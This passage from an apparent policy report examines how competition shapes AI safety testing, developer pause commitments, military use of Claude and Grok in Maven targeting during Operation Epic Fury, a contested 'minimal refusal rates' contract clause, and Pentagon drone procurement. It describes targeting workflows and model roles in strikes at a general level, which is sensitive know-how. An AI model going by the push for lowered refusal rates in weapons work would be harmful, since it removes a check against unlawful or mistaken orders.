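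The complaint had spread by the following year. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios also mentions that good tests of a model's hacking skills need more and more computing power and are becoming prohibitively expensive, a problem that has little to do with rivals' launch dates.

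The drop from six months to a few days probably overstates how much testing was lost. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month as the *Financial Times* report, explains that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI was building automated tests to keep up, alongside slower "deep dives" by experts. A company that releases several small updates instead of one big one would spend less time testing each, even without a competitor. But automation doesn't explain why testers complained about resources, and competition may be one reason for releasing so often. The testers blamed competition, but they spoke anonymously. A test plan cut short after a competitor's announcement would be stronger evidence.

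These tests mostly check for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Six more months of such testing would not show whether a model can tell an ambulance from a troop carrier, or how often it would wrongly cut off a patient's nursing care.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once waited much longer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out. He said the company was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to be the one to "kick off a race". His account flatters his own company. If it is accurate, Anthropic waited when it had no popular rival product to catch up with, and OpenAI started the race anyway.

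### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also contains a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to

- confirm that the risks had really changed,
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly,
- judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
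- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The last condition limits how far standards can fall, since OpenAI could lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but not below that rival's level. The least careful developer would still have a good deal of influence over everyone else's safeguards. The third condition is easier to meet than it looks, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second with somewhat better safeguards may add little to the total risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a later document on legal requirements, describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach.

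Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the earlier version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit the company to doing the latter alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

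The remaining promise to delay depends on what competitors do. It applies to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
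- If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
- If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first of these commitments is close to the behaviour of the leading team in the 2013 race model, which takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. None of them covers the situation that people who worry about races fear, a close rival that is careless. Anthropic added in April that it might pause in other cases, and it says in the July version of the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing". That is a statement of intent, and the company described the April change as mostly a clarification.

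Competition clearly contributed to this decision. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on an expectation, not responding to a particular rival's release. Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some planned safeguards, including protecting its models from the most capable state hackers, may be impossible for any company alone. A company with no competitors would have had the same trouble with ambiguous tests and state hackers. The February decision is therefore good evidence that rivalry weakened a promise, but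 it does not show that Anthropic tested any product less.

The same announcement also includes evidence of competition improving safety. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic introduced its own stricter safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes hiring as one way good practice spreads. Recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies "become much more interested" in it. Amodei calls this a race to the top, but also considers the race to the bottom "very real".

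Amodei's recruits are like the patients in England, because they notice a kind of quality and can go elsewhere. But they see only what a company makes public, such as a safety policy. They usually cannot find out how many days testers had with a model unless someone tells a newspaper.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on new capabilities to projects such as alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026),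 a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

If the account is right, Anthropic gave up time it could have used to get ahead, nine months after declining to promise anything of the kind. That conflicts with a strict version of the race argument, in which no company can risk being the first to slow down.

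Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of its length, though Lifland thinks the model used for the estimate gives a slightly low figure. Research and development continue during the delay, so most of the progress toward dangerous capabilities does too.

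Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland modelled both periods, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where ASI means artificial superintelligence.

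| Measure | Lifland: full automation of AI research | Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60–90 days) | 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement does not independently confirm them. Lifland assumes that the waiting period stays in force throughout the period of rapid AI progress, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Gould and Bostock explain that the waits add so little time because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon,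 but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

Outsiders also cannot tell how far the delay set the company back. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another believed that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its own safety problems, in which case Anthropic could wait without falling behind. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) that "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" was needed rather than separate decisions by each company.

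None of these estimates covers models that customers already use. Rojas notes that Anthropic's current models stay on sale during the delay, so a hospital or agency that buys one in December gets a model Anthropic finished testing before the delay.

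## What general-purpose AI does in weapons

American forces have used general-purpose AI in combat, as part of the software that helps officers choose targets. Most self-steering weapons use narrow models or older guidance without AI. The best-documented targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which the US military used in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

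### Who does what in an attack

Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used computers to search drone video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts used to spend sixteen-hour days watching footage for small anomalies. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the think tank CSIS, Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it and built the present system, a shared map that combines many sources of intelligence. In 2024, the US command responsible for the Middle East was already feeding it data from 179 sources. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that in September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000,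 up from about 50,000 in January.

The table divides an attack into seven steps.

| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals supply data | Sensors and ordinary software |
| Detect | Software marks objects in images and video | Narrow vision models |
| Identify | Each object gets a label, such as "vehicle" | Narrow models suggest the label and a person checks it |
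| Propose a target | Maven lists and ranks targets and suggests a weapon for each | General-purpose models, other software and staff, in proportions nobody has published |
| Approve | An officer orders the strike | A person |
| Guide | The weapon travels to the target | A pilot or the weapon's own guidance |
| Assess | Staff judge the damage and decide what to strike next | People, with a general-purpose model reading damage reports |

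General-purpose models matter most at the fourth step. Palantir's software passes an officer's question to a language model, along with the data and tools it may use. In examples that Palantir published in March 2026, a vision model first detects objects in images. The language model then answers questions about those detections and recommends what to do next. It therefore often relies on the vision model's labels. If the vision model has labeled a bus as a missile launcher and nobody has corrected it, the language model may rank a nonexistent launcher highly. It can also make its own mistakes, such as misreading a report.

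*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can ask the system for a list of a particular kind of target, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Maven also helps choose the weapon by comparing the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, but ordinary software can do this without a language model.

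Maven gained much of its speed before it used language models. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Palantir and Anthropic did not announce that they would bring Claude to classified networks until November 2024. An exercise is easier than a war, but the comparison suggests that narrow models and a shared map had already saved a lot of labour.

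CSIS also cites an anonymous official's estimate, given to the journalist Katrina Manson, that vision models make targeting ten times faster and language models a further five times. If both figures are right and they multiply, a task that once took 100 minutes takes 10 with vision models and 2 with both. Although the language models save only 8 minutes, that still matters to a short-staffed headquarters, because the same people could handle five times as many targets. But one unnamed official's estimate is weak evidence for either figure. RUSI, a British defence think tank, says in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that the new element appears to be the scale and pace of the Iran operations, since several armies had used AI in targeting for years.

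Maven is decision support under the definitions used here, because an officer has to approve each strike, though Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. This average doesn't measure how long an officer had for each decision, since many officers work in parallel and the staff had probably prepared some targets before the war. At this pace, the quality of the proposals matters a great deal, because a reviewer who has to deal with many of them quickly will tend to rely on the ranking.

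### Claude's part

Claude was already the established language model in Maven when the strikes on Iran began. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report, based on three people familiar with the system, that Maven was using Claude to help find and prioritise targets. By then, most parts of the military were using Maven with Claude every day. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the *Post* also reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates.

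"The system" in these reports is Maven as a whole. The coordinates may well have come from satellites and drones, with Claude only retrieving them. CSIS is more careful, saying that language models appear to add the ability to answer questions in ordinary English and to find patterns across thousands of detections over time. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that handles satellite intelligence, told Manson that the models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and work out possible responses.

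Those jobs carry different risks. If an officer asks which radar sites are active and the model leaves one out, someone can find the error by checking the data. But if the model wrongly infers that a convoy is preparing an attack, the data may fit several interpretations, and a fluent explanation can make one seem more certain than it is. Some of the work is only distantly related to weapons. Maven, for instance, uses a language model to help staff with the slow paperwork of applying the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

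The Pentagon broke with Anthropic on the eve of the war, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But in March the government had to acknowledge that it was still using Claude in the war, according to *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran* (2026), an AFP story in L'Orient Today. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that all of the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael was defending the Pentagon's own decision to switch, and he gave no figures for how often any of the three models was wrong.

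The Pentagon also has agreements with more companies than Maven is known to use. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) lists eight companies with May 2026 agreements to put their technology on classified networks. Some, such as Oracle and Amazon Web Services, are better known for cloud computing than for language models, so such an agreement doesn't show that a company's AI helps to choose targets.

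Most military users of general-purpose AI access it through GenAI.mil, a separate platform for everyday work. Stanley told Congress in May that the platform had over 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. In September, one official complained to Vincent that they still couldn't build agents there, and that work that takes 20 minutes at home takes four hours on government systems. Large user numbers are therefore weak evidence about the use of AI in weapons, and not very strong evidence about its use in office work.

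### What Stanley swore about Grok

In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI, the company behind the Grok models, over 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. The turbines power data centres, and the NAACP argues that xAI runs them without the air-pollution permits the law requires. On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and attached a sworn statement by Stanley.

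Stanley argued that losing the power plant would make xAI less able to train and improve Grok, which would harm the military. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) summarises the example that attracted most attention. A government version of Grok, the "Grok Gov Model", had helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of fighting.

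The statement was meant to persuade a court that the country needed Grok, so Stanley had no reason to mention what other models had done or what Grok did badly. The government also argued that the court had no role in reviewing its reasons for ending the case. But Stanley was under oath and ran the office responsible for Maven, so the statement's exact wording deserves attention.

The Debrief (2026) quotes in full the key sentence, in which Stanley wrote that "MSS frontier workflows", meaning the parts of the Maven Smart System that use the most advanced AI models, had "enabled" American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. Stanley then called this a testament to the efficiency that Grok had made possible. The government's lawyers changed the subject from the workflows to Grok when they quoted Stanley in the memorandum filed with the U.S. Department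 of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), writing that Grok itself "enabled" the strikes, working through Maven. Press accounts went further, and The Debrief told its readers that the chatbot had fired thousands of missiles, which Stanley's words don't support. A person can use a language model to draw up a list of targets, but a crew and a missile's guidance system then carry out the strike.

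Less than 100 hours into the campaign, its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that American forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions, according to Israel National News. Stanley's figures are almost the same, so they are probably the total for the opening of the American campaign. The Maven workflows may have had some part in nearly all of those strikes, or Stanley may have credited them with the whole total. Either way, 2,000 isn't a count of targets that Grok proposed.

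The dates make it less likely that Grok played a large role in those four days. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) appeared on 23 February, five days before the first strikes, and describes Claude as the only model available in those systems up to then. Michael later said that connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work and that the Pentagon couldn't easily have turned on another one. After the war had begun, CSIS wrote that Anthropic had powered Maven's language features to date and that it was unclear which rivals' models would be added. The most likely reading is that Claude did most of whatever a language model did in the opening strikes, and that Grok was added during the campaign or afterwards. Grok may still have played a small early role, since Stanley credits it in the second clause.

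Stanley had testified to Congress about the same campaign a month before the court filing, crediting Maven and a data platform with helping to strike more than 13,000 targets. The testimony did not mention Grok or Claude. The government emphasized Grok only when it needed to defend xAI's power supply.

"Enabled" could mean almost anything from choosing a target to summarising a maintenance report. Stanley listed targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment among the uses of Grok in Maven but did not explain how operators used it during the strikes. According to the statement, Maven's users on the top-secret network also use nearly two billion AI tokens a day, roughly 1.5 billion words. This is heavy use, but the total covers all the tasks, and long documents take many tokens. Stanley did not say how many of the 2,000 targets first appeared on a list drawn up by the model, or how many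 of its suggestions officers rejected, though both numbers would help in judging its part in the strikes.

More information may be harder to get in future. President Trump has since ordered Stanley's office rebranded, and it is now called the SIO. Experts have urged it to tell the public more, as its predecessor used to (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

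### Why drones carry small models

A targeting model on a classified network can use a building full of computers, but a small drone runs its motors, camera, radio and computer on one battery, so any power the computer uses shortens the flight. Stanley's plans for military computing include national centres of more than 100 megawatts for training the largest models, regional centres of more than 10 megawatts, and movable units of up to one megawatt for use near the fighting. The computer on a small drone typically has only a few watts or tens of watts. Cost matters too, since many of the drones Ukraine produces cost less than $1,000 each, according to Stanley.

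A large language model consists of billions of stored numbers, called parameters, and in the simplest design the computer has to read all of them to produce each token, a word or piece of a word. With 100 billion parameters at one byte each, the model fills 100 gigabytes. A small computer that can read 100 gigabytes a second would then produce about one token a second, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel about 20 metres between tokens. A vision model with 10 million parameters fills only 10 megabytes, and the same computer can run it on many images a second. Some large language models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster, but the whole model still has to fit in memory.

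The drone could instead send its pictures to a distant data centre and wait for instructions, but this adds delay and fails when an enemy jams the radio link. Jamming is one of the main reasons for putting AI on small drones. In a common arrangement in Ukraine, a pilot picks the target over a video link, and a small vision model keeps the drone pointed at it for the last part of the flight, when the link is most likely to fail. The model only has to keep locating the chosen object in the picture. The ability to summarise a contract or write computer code would not help it. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a person selected the target.

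Where a model runs also affects the consequences of its mistakes. An officer can remove a wrong entry from a target list before anyone launches a weapon. If a model on board a drone switches to the wrong vehicle after the drone has lost contact with its operator, nobody can call the drone back. But an onboard error usually affects one attack, while a targeting model that misjudges a type of building can repeat the mistake across hundreds of lists.

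AI suppliers are also easier to replace in targeting software than on drones. The Pentagon could move all of Maven's users from Claude to other models within months, because the change took place on central computers. A company that wants its model on a drone has to fit it to that aircraft's hardware. Rivalry between the large AI laboratories should therefore affect targeting software much sooner than drones, whose makers compete over things like price and resistance to jamming.

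The boundary is moving because developers keep making capable models smaller and the Pentagon wants more computing power near the front. Stanley told Congress that the office was installing Maven-linked equipment with forward units in the Middle East. Stanley described the equipment as a way to get fresh data to commanders and didn't mention using it to steer weapons.

### Spoken orders, wingmen and humanoids

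A language model can turn a commander's spoken or written order into a plan that gives each armed drone a task, while narrow software in each drone handles flying and avoids collisions. The language model then has seconds to respond instead of milliseconds, and it can run on a larger computer some distance away rather than on board.

Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX, which had just absorbed xAI, was competing in a Pentagon contest with a $100 million prize for software that turns spoken orders into instructions for drone swarms. OpenAI's models were part of another entry. The company said the models would translate commands into digital instructions but would not operate the drones or choose targets. This limits the models' role, but translation can still go wrong. If a model misidentifies the group of vehicles the commander meant, the rest of the software will carry out the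 wrong order.

Stanley's testimony mentions a related programme, Swarm Forge, which develops "semi-autonomous" swarms. The Pentagon was testing it in May 2026. The testimony doesn't mention a language model in the programme, and a swarm can work without one. Simple rules for spacing and sharing tasks are enough to keep drones together.

Start-ups have gone further in demonstrations. In February 2026, *WIRED* described how Scout AI, an American company, used language-model agents to direct a ground vehicle and two explosive drones on a military base in California. A large model interpreted a written order to destroy a truck and passed instructions to smaller models on the vehicles, which controlled more specialised driving and flying software. The drones found the truck and blew it up. This is much closer to a general-purpose model inside a weapon than anything known about Maven, because the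 smaller models ran on the machines. But it was a planned exercise with a known target, staged by a company that hopes to sell the product. One success cannot show how often the agents would pick the wrong truck when there are many on the road.

Purchases of uncrewed "wingmen", jet aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters, are further along, but these aircraft rely on a different kind of AI. In early 2026 the US Air Force was testing flight software from Collins Aerospace and Shield AI on its first two wingman designs. The companies built this software to fly military aircraft on missions, so it is narrow AI, even though it can make complicated decisions in the air. The Air Force says a person will decide when to use weapons.

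Armed humanoid robots have the weakest record of use. Foundation, a start-up in San Francisco, wants its Phantom robots to carry weapons eventually. According to *TIME*, it sent two of them to Ukraine in early 2026 for trials in support of reconnaissance, rather than to fight. Humanoids matter here because many developers now control robots with models that are related to language models and turn camera images and instructions into movements. A robot that could open a door, carry a box or pick up a rifle using the same model would be a weapon with general-purpose AI in the full sense. It would also combine the problems of both locations, because it would need a much larger model than a small drone does and would still have to work when the radio link fails.

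## Who gains from speed in military AI contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which all build leading general-purpose models (CDAO, 2025). The government can spend up to $200 million under each contract, but it may spend much less. The companies still had to compete for individual task orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

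### What the companies agreed to build and share

The contract terms stayed secret until The Intercept, an investigative news site, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including "warfighting," automated decision-making, logistics, and intelligence. These prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

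All four contracts also provide for the company and the military to exchange information. This could be worth more to a company than the fee, because rivals outside the programme have no other way to learn what military users need.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. The AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, an extract from the same article, quotes the contracts' reason for this, that the laboratories have "a clear vision of the next wave" of the technology. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls this a conflict of interest and wants independent assessments. A company that could lose a sale by reporting a danger has a reason to play it down. But outsiders know little about a model that is still in development, so the Pentagon would find it hard to manage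 without the companies' forecasts, though it could also have someone else test the models.

Whether a contract rewards haste depends largely on whether the Pentagon pays on delivery or for performance in use. Outsiders can't check which applies for most of the newer agreements. Senator Warren's office complained in July 2026 that the Pentagon had given virtually no details of its May agreements with eight companies. The Intercept has obtained OpenAI's contract for classified networks and is still waiting for the others.

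### The clause on refusals

Developers train general-purpose models to refuse some requests, such as for help making a bomb. A narrow model that marks vehicles in a video gets no such requests. An army that buys a general-purpose model therefore has to agree with the seller on what the model will refuse to do.

One version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, included a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the company agreed to it. The evidence is contradictory:

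- On 6 February 2026 OpenAI and the government signed a separate document indicating that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003 that day.
- The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft.
- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the text with the clause was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the Pentagon's lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate.
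- OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the text was an early draft. According to Evans, the company rejected the wording and the department agreed to remove it.
- A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, later said that the wording was not in any current contract with OpenAI, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026).

Bliss's statement fits OpenAI's account, but it would also be true if the clause had once been in force and the two sides had since dropped it. The simplest explanation for the rest is that two texts had the same label and the Pentagon released the wrong one, though nobody has confirmed this.

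In either case, the buyer made the request. If OpenAI's account is right, the company refused a term the Pentagon wanted and still kept the contract, even though three rivals held similar ones. Like Anthropic's six-week delay, this counts against the strictest version of the race argument.

The clause would have been partly reasonable, because a planner has to ask about explosives and a model that refuses such questions is no use for the job. But a refusal can also stop an unlawful or mistaken order. Lowering the refusal rate weakens that protection without making the model better at telling a bus from a missile launcher.

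### $200 million and $81 billion

Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The ceiling of its 2025 contract is about a quarter of one percent of that. The comparison is rough, because money from investors is not revenue and the share sale came sixteen months after the contract. But even if the contract mattered ten times as much as this suggests, it would still be small. OpenAI's contract runs for two years, so it is worth at most $100 million a year. Direct revenue is therefore a poor explanation for what these companies did, and they probably expected to gain something else.

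Companies that deploy AI quickly may win larger contracts later. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, reports that the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times what it first budgeted in 2024. Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services share a separate cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. A good relationship with the Pentagon may earn Google more from computing than from sales of its Gemini models.

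Companies also gain good standing with the government from military AI contracts. The Justice Department cited Grok's value to the military when it defended xAI's power supply against a lawsuit by the NAACP. Losing a power plant could cost xAI far more than the $200 million ceiling on its military contract. But this is only one case, and nothing shows that xAI expected such help when it signed the contract a year earlier.

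The companies may also have hoped to become hard to replace, but the evidence for this is weaker. The work of connecting a model to classified systems protects the first company to do it, but it did not stop the Pentagon from replacing Claude in Maven after its break with Anthropic. Palantir kept its place throughout. Anthropic had reached military users through Palantir's and Amazon's systems, so it depended on companies that could also carry its rivals' models.

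If the supplier of an AI model is easy to replace, laboratories gain less from being first, and the race models predict that they will cut fewer corners. Palantir gains when the Pentagon adopts AI quickly, whichever AI model the Pentagon uses.

### Companies that live on defence

Palantir's defence revenue in the 2025 fiscal year was more than four times the ceiling of one of the 2025 contracts. Anduril, which makes drones and the software that coordinates them, earned about the same. The figures in the first three columns of this table come from Toh and Ayoub, and the last column is derived from them.

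| Company | Defence revenue, fiscal 2025 | Lobbying, 2025 | Lobbying per $1,000 of defence revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | $0.15 |
| RTX | $35 billion | $10.6 million | $0.30 |
| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | $1.86 |
| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | $4.87 |

The newcomers Anduril and Palantir are still far smaller than Lockheed Martin, but in a typical year between 2016 and 2025, Anduril's defence revenue grew by 143 percent and Palantir's by 54 percent. Those were the highest and fifth-highest growth rates among the 100 largest contractors. High percentages are easier to reach from a low base, and Anduril's defence revenue was only $27 million in 2019.

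Investors expect that growth to continue and have valued the companies accordingly. A funding round in 2026 valued Anduril at $60 billion, about 66 times its defence revenue for the previous fiscal year. In February Palantir was worth $324 billion, more than four of the five biggest traditional contractors, though it also has many customers outside defence. Companies valued this way have a strong reason to want quick contracts, because if a large order is delayed by a year, they lose that year's income and may also lose investors who had counted on the growth.

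These companies also have a say in how the Pentagon buys. Toh and Ayoub give several examples:

- Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has argued that regulation and bureaucracy cost the West its ability to deter China. In 2025 the Army made Sankar a reserve officer, together with executives from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, to advise on its AI strategy. The Army says they have no part in its contracts with companies.
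- Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025 and oversees its acquisition strategy. Obadal promised to give up the remaining Anduril stock and to stay out of most decisions that affect the company's finances.
- Eric Schmidt, once the chief executive of Google, chaired a national commission on AI, and Congress wrote more than 100 of its recommendations into law in 2021.

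Two years later Schmidt founded Perennial Autonomy, a drone company that has since won a $500 million Pentagon contract, according to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026). The commission's work predates the company, so it can't have been written for Perennial Autonomy.

Toh and Ayoub believe that the industry's warnings about losing a war have added to the push for shortcuts in buying and testing. This is plausible, but none of their examples shows a company getting a specific rule changed. The Brennan Center also campaigns for stricter oversight. Its figures for the companies' revenue come from procurement data and are stronger evidence than its judgement of their influence.

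Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told the department to use one of two fast routes by default when it buys software. One is the "other transaction" agreement, which was used for the four contracts of July 2025. Congress created it to attract companies that don't usually work for the military, but it also frees the parties from many procurement rules, including those that require competition and certified cost data. Spending under such agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024.

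A buyer can move faster by having fewer bidders. In 2025 the U.S. Army combined all 75 of its Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The agreement saves time on each later order but gives rivals fewer chances to bid. If software reaches soldiers too early under this agreement, the cause is more likely to be Palantir's wish to grow and the Army's wish to have the software soon than pressure from a competing bidder.

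### How the Pentagon runs a race for drones

The Pentagon has deliberately set up a race among makers of small attack drones. Its Drone Dominance programme is a two-year, $1.1 billion effort, according to UAS Vision's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. Military operators fly the companies' drones in a series of contests called Gauntlets, and the best performers get the largest orders. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones after the second contest and wants more than 200,000 by 2027.

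Ranking matters a great deal to a young company. Neros, which competitive drone racers founded in 2023, came first in one of the two categories and third in the other, and won an order for 14,000 drones. Perennial, which came first in the other category, won an order for 8,000. Terrill puts Neros's total orders from the programme at roughly $100 million. That is half the ceiling of an OpenAI or Google contract, but Neros has little other income.

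The Pentagon also pays for speed in its Drone Dominance program. In the first round, companies had to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). Those that finished early could win extra orders. Neros delivered its 2,400 drones by early July and received an order for 2,000 more. In the second round, the ability to meet production deadlines became a pass-or-fail test, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II*.

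The drones came late despite these rewards. By 25 August, more than five months after the first contest, the companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order, or 60 percent, and only three of the eleven companies had completed their orders. The delay was probably caused by a shortage of parts made outside China, which American law requires for military drones. A strong incentive to hurry therefore does not prove that anything went into use early.

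The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family Win* reports that most of the start-ups competing for $300 million in contracts failed to comply with the ban on Chinese parts. Skycutter, a British company, complied by redesigning a drone with its Ukrainian partner SkyFall. A Skycutter representative told Axios, in *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026), that SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month. At that rate, it could build the Pentagon's whole second-round order in about two weeks. The Pentagon could have had many more drones sooner if it had accepted Chinese parts, so it accepts delay for a quality it cares about. It could likewise require entrants to pass a test of whether their drones keep tracking the right vehicle.

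Competition also seems to have improved the drones. In the first contest, only 24 percent of them reached 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 models that the operators tested at long distance reached 15. The real improvement may be smaller, because the first figure counts individual drones and the second counts models. The second field was also stronger, since only 19 of 49 companies had passed the qualifying round, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2*. One would expect sellers to improve range, because the buyer can easily measure it. They have no such reason to improve a quality that earns no points, such as sparing a civilian car parked beside the target.

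This programme is good evidence of how a buyer can create a race, but not evidence about general-purpose AI. Neros says its drone can fly itself to a target an operator has selected, a task usually done by a narrow model.

### Thirty days from public release

For general-purpose models, the Pentagon set the pace in a memo of 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, gave these deadlines in its AI strategy:

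| Time allowed | Counted from | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | A model's release to the public | The military can use the model |
| 90 days (9 April 2026) | The memo | The AI office has benchmarks for "model objectivity", to be used in choosing models |
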